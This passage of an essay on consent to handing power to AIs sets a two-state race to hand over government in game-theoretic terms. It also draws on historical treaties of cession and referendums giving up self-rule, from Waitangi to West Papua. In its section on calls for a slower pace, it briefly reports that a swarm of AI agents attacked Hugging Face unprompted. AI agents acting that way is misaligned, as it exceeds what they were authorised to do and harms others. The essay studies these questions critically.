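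The handover might still be justified even if voters agreed to it under coercion. *Cause for coercion* discusses governments whose earlier failures left them relying on compulsion during the Covid-19 pandemic. It separates the question of whether this is troubling from whether such governments must therefore do without compulsion. A government may be right to quarantine a traveller who objects, and an emergency handover might be justified in the same way. Its sponsors would then have to defend it as compulsion, and could not also claim that people had consented.

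### A race between two states

Suppose that two states, A and B, each decide whether to hand their government and army over to AIs. Each state would most like to be the only one to do so, because it expects an AI-run state to dominate one run by slower humans. It would next prefer that neither hands over, then that both do. The worst result is to be the only state that people still run. If 4 stands for the best result and 1 for the worst, the payoffs are these, with A's first:

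| | B keeps control | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps control** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A hands over** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps control, A gets 4 by handing over and 3 by keeping control. If B hands over, A gets 2 by handing over and 1 by keeping control. A therefore does better by handing over in either case, and the same is true for B. Both states hand over and get 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

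Even if both governments won honest and well-informed referendums, A's voters agreed only to A's handover, in circumstances they couldn't control. Nobody asked them to choose between a world in which AIs run both states and a world in which people run both. If asked, both electorates would have chosen people. A's voters could foresee the result and preferred it to being left behind, so as far as A's own institutions go, their consent may be as good as that of a patient who accepts treatment because of an illness. But the pressure on A's voters comes from B's handover, and A's handover puts the same pressure on B's voters.

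Promising to refrain wouldn't solve the problem. Hobbes argued that where no common power enforces agreements, anyone who keeps a promise before the other side does exposes himself to an enemy. Kokotajlo and his colleagues suggest that AIs could be the common power. The United States and China can't rely on each other's leaders to keep their word, but both might trust suitably trained AIs to enforce a treaty between them. That would be a handover at the second rung, and it would be closer to real consent than two separate handovers because the two states would choose the result together. They would still need a reason to prefer it to a treaty enforced by human inspectors.

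If states took many small, reversible steps, they might manage without an enforcer, because each could hold back for as long as the other did. Suppose the payoffs measure how much each result is worth, and one breach would end the restraint for good. A state that breached would gain one point once and lose one point in every later round, so it would gain nothing overall if it expected at least one more round. A permanent handover removes the later rounds, so the other state could not respond to a breach.

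The numbers could also be wrong. If AIs might turn on whoever installs them, handing over alone could be worth 2.5 instead of 4. Each state would rather keep control as long as the other did. If *p* is the chance that the other hands over, keeping control is worth 3 − 2*p* on average and handing over is worth 2.5 − 0.5*p*, so handing over is better when *p* is more than one third. Two states that both wanted to keep control could end up handing over because each thought the other probably would.

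### If it is going to happen anyway

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. If one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. His claim is about building AI, and he opposes giving it political power, but people make similar claims about handovers. A reader of Kokotajlo's draft had often heard people treat a handover as the inevitable end point of developing superintelligence. The reader worried that the draft's definition of a trust handover would let someone slide from one claim to another, perhaps without noticing. The first claim, which is hard to deny, is that the AIs in an automated economy could take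 over if they all acted together. The second is that some very risky handover is bound to happen.

If a handover really is inevitable, people's agreement can change only its terms, such as the date, the choice of AIs and what people keep. These terms matter, but choosing them isn't consenting to the handover, just as a dying patient who chooses to die at home rather than in a hospital hasn't agreed to die. An honest referendum would ask only about the terms.

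If the claim is false, the people who make it mislead voters about their alternatives, like a surgeon who tells Mohr he will operate whatever she says. They may also make the claim come true. In the version of the race where handing over alone is worth 2.5, a government that wanted to keep control would hand over too once it believed its rival was more than one-third likely to do so, and a confident forecast could be enough to convince it of that.

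The claim that others will do it can also be true of each company or state and false of all of them together. Each of five companies could truthfully say that the other four would go ahead without it, and all five could still stop if they agreed to. The claim gives one company good reason to doubt that stopping alone would help, but it doesn't show that humanity has no way to refuse.

### The calls for a slower pace

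By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk and would give the public more time to deliberate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

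Governments were less willing. President Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and China's Global Times described the proposal as a way to preserve American dominance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei also doesn't want a slowdown that lets China overtake. Both governments seem to fear the payoff of 1.

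The companies went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. The two statements are compatible because one company can stop while others continue. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, and Amodei wanted Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

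On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes the company as saying that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future. But OpenAI is in a position like that of one state in the two-state race. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals are as careful. According to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, it wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

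These statements come from companies with products to sell, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public two weeks earlier. The delays are better evidence than the essays because the companies gave something up to make them. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But postponing a training run shows only that a company can wait. To choose freely, the world would have to be able to refuse for much longer, and to refuse the transfer of power as well as the next model.

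Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would come closer to a refusal. It would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If it passed, it would govern only the United States, and another country could still attempt a handover alone. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but to refuse a handover together, each government would also have to check which decisions the other had already given to its AIs. Amodei warns in his own plan that compliance would be hard to verify.

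## Treaties that ceded sovereignty under unequal power

Whole peoples have come under new rulers by agreement, at least on paper. In a cession, one party transfers sovereignty over a territory or people to another by treaty. Britain and the United States obtained many cessions from weaker nations in the nineteenth century. For four of them, the records are good enough to check who agreed, what they thought they were agreeing to, and what would have happened if they had refused. The new rulers were human, unlike the successors in an AI handover, but the same three questions about consent apply to both.

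### Two texts at Waitangi

In 1839 the British government sent a naval captain, William Hobson, to make a treaty with the Māori chiefs of New Zealand. More and more British subjects were settling there, and a private firm, the New Zealand Company, planned to bring many more. The government thought it needed Māori consent before it could set up any administration, according to *Signing of te Tiriti* by the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that New Zealand's Parliament created in 1975 to inquire into Māori claims against the Crown. The chiefs were in a strong position, since perhaps 80,000 Māori then shared the country with about 2,000 Europeans.

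Hobson and his helpers wrote the Treaty of Waitangi in English, and the missionary Henry Williams and his son translated it into Māori. The two versions differ on the main point, which is what the chiefs ceded to the Crown.

| Article | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chiefs cede sovereignty | The chiefs give *kāwanatanga*, or governorship |
| 2 | They keep their lands, forests and fisheries for as long as they wish; only the Crown may buy land | They keep *tino rangatiratanga*, full chiefly authority; they agree to sell land to the Queen at agreed prices |
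| 3 | Māori receive royal protection and the rights of British subjects | Māori receive the same rights and duties as the people of England |

*Kāwanatanga* comes from *kāwana*, the Māori form of "governor". The chiefs knew the word from the New Testament, where Pontius Pilate is a governor, and from the Governor of New South Wales. It was weaker than the words Williams had used in 1835, when he translated a declaration of independence in which northern chiefs kept all sovereign power. That translation used *kīngitanga* (kingship) and *mana*, a chief's authority over land and people. The historian Ruth Ross drew attention to the change in a 1972 article. About half the chiefs who signed at Waitangi had also signed the declaration, so they had reason to think that the treaty left their *mana* intact.

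Hobson read out the Treaty of Waitangi on 5 February 1840 and expected the chiefs to think about it for three days. According to NZHistory's *Gathering signatures from around the country*, the chiefs called him back the next morning. As the first chief came up to sign, the mission printer, William Colenso, asked Hobson whether he thought the chiefs understood the articles. By Colenso's account, Hobson replied that if they didn't, it was no fault of his.

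Between 43 and 46 chiefs signed that day. Missionaries, traders and officials then held about 50 more meetings around the country, and by September roughly 540 people had signed, including 13 women. All but 39 of them signed the Māori text.

In *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014), the Waitangi Tribunal found that the chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi in the north in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. Hobson wanted the power to make law for everyone, but he and his agents told the chiefs that he needed authority over British subjects to keep the peace and protect Māori. The chiefs asked for assurances that the governor would be their equal, and they signed on that basis. The Tribunal held that the agreement consisted of what the chiefs accepted after those explanations. Britain had drafted the treaty, so it was up to Britain to make its intentions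 clear. This is close to Manson and O'Neill's rule that people who ask for consent must speak in terms their listeners can follow.

The finding covers about 115 signatories, roughly a fifth of the total, though nearly all the others signed the same Māori text. It also contradicted the Tribunal's earlier reports, as the NZ Herald noted.

Critics think the Tribunal got the history wrong. The historian Paul Moon accused it of rewriting the past with little regard for evidence and of making too much of the 1835 declaration, which British officials at the time had thought silly. Hobson's Pledge, a group that campaigns against separate political rights for Māori, argues that the chiefs' own speeches show they understood what they were giving up. One of its examples is Te Kemara, who spoke against Hobson on 5 February and, in Colenso's record, objected to having the "Governor high up, up, up, and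 Te Kemara down low".

Te Kemara plainly saw what a governor might become. But he signed the next day, and his speech doesn't show whether he had accepted a lower place or believed Hobson's assurances that he wouldn't have one. The group also cites speeches from an 1860 conference of chiefs near Auckland, but those are better evidence of what chiefs thought after twenty years of British government than of what Hobson had told them.

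Another objection accepts more of the Tribunal's conclusion. The law professor David Williams (2014), in *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti*, describes a thesis in which Ned Fletcher argues that the two texts can be reconciled. Fletcher thinks the men who framed the English text wanted a government for the settlers and meant tribal government and custom to continue, because British sovereignty elsewhere in the empire often left room for other law. If he is right, the chiefs may have validly ceded a limited sovereignty. The Crown later took much more than that, going beyond their consent as Anna Mohr's surgeon went beyond hers when he operated on the other ear.

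Nobody punished chiefs for refusing to sign the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, but refusing had no effect. Hobson proclaimed sovereignty over all of New Zealand on 21 May, more than three months before the last chief signed. NZHistory's *Hobson proclaims British sovereignty over New Zealand* suggests he may have hurried because of rumours that the New Zealand Company was setting up its own government. Te Wherowhero, the most powerful chief in Waikato, never signed. Hobson's agents sailed past Taranaki because it had no natural harbour, according to the Waitangi Treaty Grounds. By 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori, and in the 1860s the government fought wars in Waikato and Taranaki and confiscated more than a million hectares.

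In 2022 the Tribunal found that the Crown's conduct in the north between 1840 and 1900 had breached the treaty's principles. Ministers have responded to such findings by treating the Crown's authority as separate from the chiefs' consent. After the 2014 report Chris Finlayson, the minister for treaty negotiations, said there was no question that the Crown has sovereignty. The Labour leader, Chris Hipkins, from the other side of politics, takes a similar view in Te Ao Māori News' *Chris Hipkins on Te Tiriti and Labour's position on a Treaty Commission* (2026). He says that Māori never ceded sovereignty and that the Crown asserted it, but that the country will still have one government.

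In November 2024 the small ACT Party, a member of the governing coalition, introduced a Treaty Principles Bill to define by statute what the treaty requires. Its first principle gave Parliament full power to make laws, which would have settled the disputed point without any new agreement from Māori. More than 40,000 people protested outside Parliament. The public made 300,000 submissions, 90% opposing the bill and 8% supporting it, although people who write to a committee are not a representative sample. Parliament rejected the bill by 112 votes to 11 on 10 April 2025, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice.

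The argument continued into the November 2026 election. Te Ao Māori News' *Where the parties stand on Māori policy as post-election talks loom* (2026) reports that ACT wants to stop the Tribunal from reviewing current policy and that its ally New Zealand First wants to abolish the Tribunal within 100 days. The final count left their coalition one seat short of a majority.

### A treaty the Cherokee government had refused

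The Cherokee Nation of the 1830s had a written constitution, a National Council and an elected principal chief, John Ross. It also had about seven million acres in the south-eastern United States that white settlers wanted. Georgia had declared Cherokee laws void and was giving away Cherokee farms by lottery. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but President Andrew Jackson did nothing to stop the state.

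In October 1835 a full Cherokee council rejected an offer of five million dollars for the nation's land. President Jackson's negotiator, John Schermerhorn, then called a meeting at New Echota, Georgia, and warned that he would count anyone who stayed away as agreeing to its decisions. Principal Chief John Ross was in Washington. The North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *The Treaty of New Echota and the Trail of Tears* (2016) puts attendance at about 500, out of a nation of 16,000. On 29 December a committee of twenty signed away the land for five million dollars and territory in what is now Oklahoma. The treaty's preamble describes the Cherokees as "anxious to make some arrangements" with the United States.

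William Davis, a federal officer enrolling Cherokees for the move, wrote to Washington that Schermerhorn seemed to want to conceal how few people had come to New Echota. He warned that the government would need force to carry out such a treaty. According to Access Genealogy, which reprints the letter, Ross's delegation brought protests with signatures representing nearly 16,000 people. That is almost the whole nation, so the total must include children and may include mistakes, but even half of it would be sixteen times the attendance at New Echota.

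In May 1836 the Senate approved the Treaty of New Echota by 31 votes to 15. Treaties need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which here meant 31 of 46, so the treaty would have failed if one supporter had changed sides.

The signers had a serious case. Elias Boudinot, a newspaper editor who signed with the Cherokee leader Major Ridge and Ridge's son John, argued in 1837 that when a majority cannot see the destruction ahead, a minority may "do what the majority would do if they understood their condition". This is an appeal to hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give if they knew more. Boudinot was right that neither Georgia nor Jackson would relent. But the other Cherokees could see settlers moving into their neighbours' houses. They disagreed with him about how to respond, and some thought leaving their homeland was worse than anything Georgia might do. His argument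 would also allow any faction to sign for a nation if it thought the rest were ignorant.

All but about 2,000 Cherokees stayed despite the treaty. In 1838 General Winfield Scott arrived with 3,000 federal troops to drive them out. DocsTeach's *Cherokee Petition in Protest of the New Echota Treaty* gives the usual estimate that about 4,000 of the 16,000 died. In June 1839, in the new territory, other Cherokees killed Boudinot and both Ridges. Cherokee law made selling the nation's land without its authority a capital crime, and the Ridges had supported that law.

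The United States has always considered the treaty valid because the Senate ratified it. The Cherokee Nation now relies on it too. In 2019 the Nation named Kimberly Teehee as the delegate to the House of Representatives that the treaty had promised. Relying on the treaty in this way does not amount to accepting it after the fact. Someone who lost her house through a forged contract could reasonably demand what the contract promised her while still denying that she signed it.

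### A petition against annexation

On 17 January 1893 a committee of mostly businessmen and lawyers of American and European descent overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani of Hawaii. The American minister had landed 162 marines and sailors from a warship the day before. The queen yielded in writing to "the superior force of the United States", but only until the US government could undo what its minister had done.

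President Grover Cleveland sent an investigator, who blamed the minister. Cleveland then asked the new rulers to restore the queen, but they refused. In 1894 a Senate committee under John Morgan cleared the American forces of wrongdoing, and the new rulers declared a republic. They wrote its constitution in a convention where they had given themselves more than half the seats, and voters had to swear an oath against the monarchy.

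In June 1897 three representatives of the Republic of Hawaii signed a treaty of annexation with the new president, William McKinley, according to the UNT Web Archive. One of them, Lorrin Thurston, had helped lead the overthrow of the Hawaiian monarchy.

Two Hawaiian organisations, one for men and one for women, held meetings on the five main islands between 11 September and 2 October. They collected 21,269 signatures against annexation on a petition in Hawaiian and English. That is about 55% of the 39,000 Native Hawaiians and people of mixed descent in the census count cited by the National Archives. Images of Old Hawaiʻi reports that 4,938 of the signatures came from minors, so the petition doesn't measure adult opinion exactly. But no comparable number of Hawaiians signed anything in favour of annexation.

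Four delegates took the petition to Washington. By February 1898 the treaty had only 46 reliable supporters in the Senate, and it needed 60 votes if all 90 senators were present. Then the United States went to war with Spain, and annexationists argued that it needed Hawaii for the fighting in the Philippines. Like the Polish organisers of 1773, they avoided the obstacle by changing the procedure. They proposed a joint resolution instead of a treaty, which reduced the requirement to a simple majority in each house, and McKinley signed it on 7 July.

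The 1898 resolution annexing Hawaii states that the republic had consented "in due form" under its constitution. Defenders of annexation could add that other governments recognised the republic and that Congress had annexed Texas by joint resolution in 1845. But Texans had voted to join the United States, and Hawaii never held a vote on annexation. Native Hawaiians were by then little more than a third of the islands' 109,000 residents, which was a good reason to ask the other residents as well. The republic did not ask them, and gave no vote at all to the Chinese and Japanese labourers who made up much of the population.

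The petitions then lay in the US National Archives for most of a century, while many books described Hawaiians as quietly accepting annexation. The scholar Noenoe Silva found them in the 1990s, and a complete copy came back to the islands in 1998, according to the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa Library. Congress had already apologised in a resolution of November 1993. It admitted that American agents and citizens had taken part in the overthrow, and that the Native Hawaiian people had never directly given up their claims to sovereignty, whether through their monarchy or in a vote. The resolution did not settle those claims, and in 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the apology did not prevent the state from selling land that had passed to the United States at annexation.

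### Fiji, where the chiefs made the offer

Fiji is the strongest candidate for a willing cession because its chiefs proposed it. Cakobau, chief of the small island of Bau, whom Europeans called King of Fiji, first offered the islands to Britain in 1858. The United States was demanding more than 40,000 dollars from him for losses that included a fire at its commercial agent's house, and had sent warships to press the claim. Britain sent Colonel William Smythe to investigate. He reported that Cakobau was only one of several leading chiefs and could not speak for all the islands, and Britain declined the offer.

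In 1871 settlers helped Cakobau form a national government in Fiji. According to *The lead-up to cession*, an opinion column in The Fiji Times, his white backers held the real power, and the government ran further into debt until the chiefs had little choice but to cede. Cakobau offered the islands to Britain again in about 1872, when the debts became overwhelming, and in March 1874 the chiefs made another, conditional offer.

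Sir Hercules Robinson, the governor of New South Wales, came to reply in September. Papers Past's *The Cession of Fiji* preserves a newspaper correspondent's account of his talk with Cakobau aboard a British warship. Robinson said that the Queen could accept only an unconditional cession, and that it was "merely a question of yes or no". He promised that Britain would treat the chiefs liberally, take over the king's personal debts and look into land claims fairly. He also said that Britain would much rather not have the islands. Cakobau agreed that making conditions was not chief-like. He said that when he gave another chief a canoe, he didn't say which days the man could sail it. He gave it outright and trusted the man to make the return he knew Cakobau expected.

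The parties in Fiji came much closer to a shared understanding of the terms, which was missing at Waitangi. The chiefs chose the interpreter, who read the documents aloud in Fijian before anyone signed. *The Deed of Cession of Fiji to Great Britain*, available on PacLII, transfers "full sovereignty and dominion" and lets the Queen prescribe the constitution and the laws. Nobody who heard a fair translation could have thought the deed only appointed a governor for the settlers.

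Cakobau compared the cession to giving a chief a canoe, and he seems to have thought that the gift put the Queen under an obligation. The deed records that the chiefs were relying on her "justice and generosity". In English law, however, someone who makes an unconditional gift has no claim to anything in return. Both sides understood what was being handed over, but they may have understood differently what Britain would owe for it. In the twentieth century, Fijian chiefs treated the deed as a bargain, citing it when they asked Britain to keep Fijian interests paramount.

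Cakobau could refuse, though he had reason to fear the result. He said Fiji would become driftwood for the first passer-by to pick up, and the white "cormorants" would swallow the Fijians. He also had a powerful rival in the Tongan chief Maʻafu. Robinson threatened none of this, so Cakobau was more like a patient who agrees to surgery because he is ill than a robbery victim. But many of the settlers were British subjects, and one could argue, using Wertheimer's moral baseline, that Britain already had a duty to control them. If so, Britain was asking for sovereignty in return for something it already owed Fiji. Robinson also offered to explain what Britain would do if Cakobau refused, but added that he didn't want to confuse the king with too many points at once. The correspondent records no reply to that offer, so Cakobau may have agreed without hearing what Britain would do if he refused.

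The weakest part of the cession was the chiefs' authority to make it. Cakobau and twelve other chiefs signed the final deed on 10 October 1874 for themselves and "their respective tribes", but it covered all of Fiji's islands and everyone living on them, perhaps 150,000 people. Cakobau told Robinson that "all our people obey us". Smythe had doubted this, and many communities in the highlands of Viti Levu, the largest island, had never obeyed Cakobau. In 1876 the first resident governor, Sir Arthur Gordon, sent armed forces to subdue them.

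Soon after the cession, in January 1875, the warship that brought Cakobau home from a visit to Sydney also brought measles, which killed perhaps 40,000 people, more than a quarter of the population. Fijians nevertheless kept far more of their land than Māori, who lost most of theirs despite a written guarantee. The Fijian deed gave the Crown all land that no chief or tribe was using or would need for support, which could have meant most of the country. Fijians kept their land largely because the governor, Gordon, chose to treat nearly all the unsold land as belonging to Fijian clans, which still own more than four-fifths of Fiji. Fiji became independent in 1970, on the anniversary of the deed.

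Supporters of British rule presented Fiji as a model at the time. *Annexation of Fiji*, published two months after the cession in the Waka Maori, a New Zealand government newspaper, told Māori readers that the owners of the soil had ceded it "voluntarily and unconditionally". That is a fair description of the thirteen chiefs' decision, allowing for their debts and fears, but it isn't accurate about the highlanders.

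### Who may sign for a people

The numbers who signed were small in every case, and two of the peoples left written evidence of how many objected.

| Agreement | Who signed | People it bound | Recorded opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waitangi, 1840 | About 540 chiefs and others | Perhaps 80,000 Māori | Several leading chiefs did not sign |
| New Echota, 1835 | A committee of 20 | About 16,000 Cherokees | Protests for nearly 16,000 |
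| Hawaii, 1897 (never ratified) | Three officials of the republic | 39,000 Native Hawaiians and 70,000 others | 21,269 signatures |
| Fiji, 1874 | 13 chiefs | Perhaps 150,000 | Highland resistance, 1876 |

Three officials can validly sign a treaty for a hundred million people if those people have authorised them. But international lawyers usually ask only whether a government is in control. In 1923 William Howard Taft, then the US chief justice, arbitrated a dispute between Britain and Costa Rica over the acts of Federico Tinoco, who had seized power there. He ruled that Tinoco's government could bind the country because it had actually governed, regardless of the constitution. This rule helps foreigners know whom to deal with, and a country should not be able to escape its debts by changing its rulers. But it also lets a foreign power help install a government and then accept the country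 from it, which is roughly what happened in Hawaii.

Hugo Grotius, whom Rousseau attacked for letting a people give itself to a king, argued in 1625 that when a ruler transfers part of a people to someone else, that part must also agree. By this standard, Cakobau could perhaps sign for Bau but not for the highlands. Māori had no king in 1840, and each chief spoke for his own *hapū*, or kin group, so by the same reasoning the five hundred signatures bound at most the groups whose chiefs had signed.

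The stronger party also tended to decide who counted as a representative. After New Echota, Jackson's officials told Ross that the president no longer recognised any Cherokee government in the east. Britain accepted Cakobau's title only once it wanted Fiji. A people can try to prevent this by deciding in advance who may accept an offer and how many must agree, but the stronger party may ignore those rules. The Cherokees had such rules, and the United States signed the treaty with people they hadn't authorised. In 1868 the United States agreed that any further Lakota cession would need the signatures of three-quarters of their adult men, and within nine years it broke that agreement to take the Black Hills.

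## Votes to give up self-rule, and the law on forced agreement

A few chiefs' signatures are poor evidence of what a whole people wants. The obvious remedy is a vote, or at least a public meeting. In the twentieth century, Newfoundland, Bikini Atoll and West Papua all gave up control of their own affairs after some such procedure.

### Newfoundland's parliament suspends itself

Newfoundland is now part of Canada, but in the 1920s it was a self-governing dominion of the British Empire, like Canada. Its government had borrowed heavily to build a railway and to fight in the First World War, and the price of fish fell when the war ended. By 1932 the government owed $97 million, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Collapse of Responsible Government, 1929-1934*, and debt payments and relief for the destitute took almost all its tax revenue. That year a rally against the prime minister,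 Richard Squires, became a riot. The crowd ransacked the parliament building, and Squires resigned.

Many people blamed the politicians for the debt. Merchants who had never much liked elected government began to suggest putting an appointed commission in charge. A prominent labour leader agreed, arguing that a government that didn't need votes could take painful decisions. Frederick Alderdice, a merchant, won the next election after promising to look into the idea but to do nothing about it without the people's consent.

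Once in office, Alderdice proposed to pay only part of what Newfoundland owed each year. Britain feared for the credit of its empire and Canada feared for its banks, so both helped with the payments while a royal commission under Lord Amulree investigated. In November 1933 Amulree recommended that Britain guarantee the debt and that an appointed Commission of Government run the country. Self-government would return once Newfoundland could support itself and its people asked for it. Britain insisted that Alderdice hold neither an election nor a referendum. The legislature asked the Crown to suspend the constitution, and the commissioners took office on 16 February 1934.

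MacKay (1934), in *Newfoundland Reverts to the Status of a Colony*, wrote that the country had "voluntarily reverted" to colonial rule, an event without precedent in the Empire. Elected members had requested the change, and Amulree's report was popular. But Alderdice had broken his promise to ask the voters, and Britain had helped to block the main alternative, a partial default, before offering a rescue. Locke's limits on what a majority may do also make it doubtful that a legislature elected for a few years had the authority to abolish elections.

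Newfoundland had no elections and no legislature for 15 years, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The Commission of Government, 1934-1949*. The sociologist James Overton notes that Thomas Lodge, one of the first commissioners, called the arrangement a "dictatorship".

The Second World War brought American and Canadian military bases and jobs to Newfoundland. By the early 1940s the government was running a surplus, which met the first of Amulree's conditions. The second, a request from the people for self-government, was harder to meet because without a parliament they had no official way to make one. Britain did nothing until the war was over. Then, instead of restoring self-government, it had Newfoundlanders elect a 45-member National Convention to recommend options for a referendum. In January 1948 the convention voted 29 to 16 against including union with Canada. Britain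 put union on the ballot anyway, after its supporters organised a large petition.

| Option | 3 June 1948 | 22 July 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to self-government | 44.6% | 47.7% |
| Union with Canada | 41.1% | 52.3% |
| Keep the Commission | 14.3% | Not offered |

The people who wanted to keep the Commission seem to have decided the result. If the same people voted both times, about four of them moved to union for every one who moved to self-government. If about 3,500 union voters had chosen self-government in July, Newfoundland would have become self-governing again. Instead, it joined Canada on 31 March 1949.

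Opponents of union argued that Britain had promised to give back self-government, and that a restored parliament should have negotiated with Canada as an equal. Supporters could reply that a referendum with three options gave people more choice than restoring the old system would have. The July vote had high turnout and an uncertain outcome, and it is far better evidence of consent than the legislature's vote of 1933. But Britain chose the options put to voters in 1948 while it still held the power it had promised to return.

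### A request at Bikini, and a second one for the cameras

In late January 1946 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff chose Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands where 167 people lived, as the site for a series of atomic tests. The United States had taken the islands from Japan during the war. Weisgall (1980) describes what followed in *The Nuclear Nomads of Bikini Atoll*, using official Navy records, but he was the islanders' lawyer and wasn't neutral.

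On Sunday 10 February the American military governor, Commodore Ben Wyatt, spoke to the islanders after church. He compared them to the children of Israel, whom God had led to the Promised Land. He said that scientists wanted to learn to use the bomb for the good of mankind and to end all wars, and asked whether the islanders would sacrifice their island "for the welfare of all men". After they talked it over, their chief, Juda, answered for them. In the Navy's version, he said his people would be pleased to go if the tests would benefit mankind. Charles Sturt University's *A Short History of the People of Bikini Atoll* gives a less cheerful reply: "We will go believing that everything is in the hands of God."

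The best-known images of this agreement seem to come from 7 March, the day the islanders left, when cameramen filmed them and Wyatt re-enacting the meeting. CriticalPast, an archive of historical footage, describes a Navy film in which sailors use a clapboard, Wyatt tells his interpreter what to say, and Juda stands to answer. Wyatt replies that with everything in God's hands "it must be good". The islanders had repeated their last church service three times because the photographers didn't like their angles, and the Navy delayed the departure by a day to suit the press. By then, ships for the tests were already arriving.

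Nobody threatened the islanders, but they had watched the United States defeat Japan, and Americans had since given them food and medical care and built them a school. Weisgall concludes that they thought they were powerless to resist, and that staying was not a realistic choice. They also had little chance of understanding the request. The Bikini Project points out that Marshallese had no words for radiation or fallout, and that the islanders had no lawyer or written agreement.

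According to Weisgall, the Navy's records don't show whether anyone told the islanders when, or whether, they could go home. They had only a promise that they would get the atoll back when the United States no longer needed it for testing. Wyatt's superiors had told him to promise no compensation beyond a chance to submit claims for damages.

The islanders went to Rongerik, an uninhabited atoll with about a quarter of Bikini's land. Time's *Atomic Age Look Homeward Angel* described Rongerik as just as large as Bikini, with more coconuts. Within two months the islanders asked to go home, and the Navy refused. In early 1948 a medical officer found them starving. The Navy moved them to a camp, and then to Kili, a small island with no lagoon, where their lagoon fishing skills were useless.

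The United States exploded 23 nuclear devices at Bikini between 1946 and 1958. One of them, in 1954, was a hydrogen bomb, a type of weapon that did not exist when Wyatt made his request. It vaporised several small islands.

In 1968 President Johnson announced that Bikini was safe to live on, and some families moved back. The island's coconuts were radioactive, and the government's scientists had assumed that each person would consume about nine grams of coconut a day. The true figure was 600 or 700 grams. In 1975 the islanders sued for a proper radiation survey, telling the court that to make "an intelligent decision" they had to weigh their wish to return against the risks. They lacked the information to do that. In August 1978 ships took away the 139 people then living on Bikini.

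Most of their descendants still live elsewhere. On 1 October 2026 the UN human rights office called on the United States to make full reparations to the Marshall Islands, as Tahiti Infos' *Essais nucléaires américains* (2026) reports. A Marshallese senator told the UN Human Rights Council that his people had suffered deception and exploitation under American trusteeship. The United States has previously said that it has settled all claims and provided more than 600 million dollars, according to a Reuters story in HotNews.ro's *Insulele pe care SUA și-au testat armele nucleare sunt din nou*.

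The promise of return may well have been sincere. But Wyatt could not know whether the United States could keep it, because the tests were meant to find out what the bombs would do.

### A unanimous vote in West Papua

The Netherlands kept the western half of New Guinea when the rest of the Dutch East Indies became Indonesia. In the 1962 New York Agreement, it agreed to give up the territory, and Indonesia took over in 1963. Papuans had no part in the negotiations, but the agreement promised them an act of self-determination by the end of 1969, in which all adults could take part in accordance with international practice.

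Indonesian officials selected 1,025 delegates from a population of about 800,000 instead of holding a general vote. They gathered the delegates in eight assemblies between 14 July and 2 August 1969, with soldiers present. Each assembly was to reach a consensus by discussion, and every delegate agreed that the territory should stay part of Indonesia.

Indonesia defended the method as its own tradition of deliberation, and argued that a ballot was impractical in roadless mountains where few people could read. The argument had some basis, since twelve of the fourteen constituencies voted in two stages when the Dutch held elections there in 1961. But voters who couldn't read had been able to vote in those elections by whispering a name to the polling staff. The UN's representative, Fernando Ortiz-Sanz, suggested ordinary voting at least in the towns, but Indonesia refused.

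The unanimity is evidence against the result. If only one Papuan in a hundred had wanted independence and officials had picked the delegates at random, the chance that all 1,025 would favour Indonesia would have been 0.99 to the power of 1,025, or about 1 in 30,000. For unanimity to be as likely as not, fewer than one person in about 1,500 could have wanted independence, yet an armed independence movement was already fighting in the territory.

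The calculation assumes that delegates answer independently, but in a consensus meeting they don't. Opponents may change their minds, or keep quiet once they see which side most others favor. This explains how the assemblies could be unanimous, but it also makes their answer worthless as a measure of opinion, since a meeting that must end in agreement will do so whatever its members think. A 70% vote for Indonesia in a secret ballot would have been much better evidence of consent. It would also have shown how many people refused, so that someone could ask what they were owed.

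Ortiz-Sanz reported reservations about how free the process was. The General Assembly took note of the result in November 1969 by 84 votes to none, with 30 abstentions. Papuan fighters and the Indonesian army are still at war.

### What the law requires of a vote

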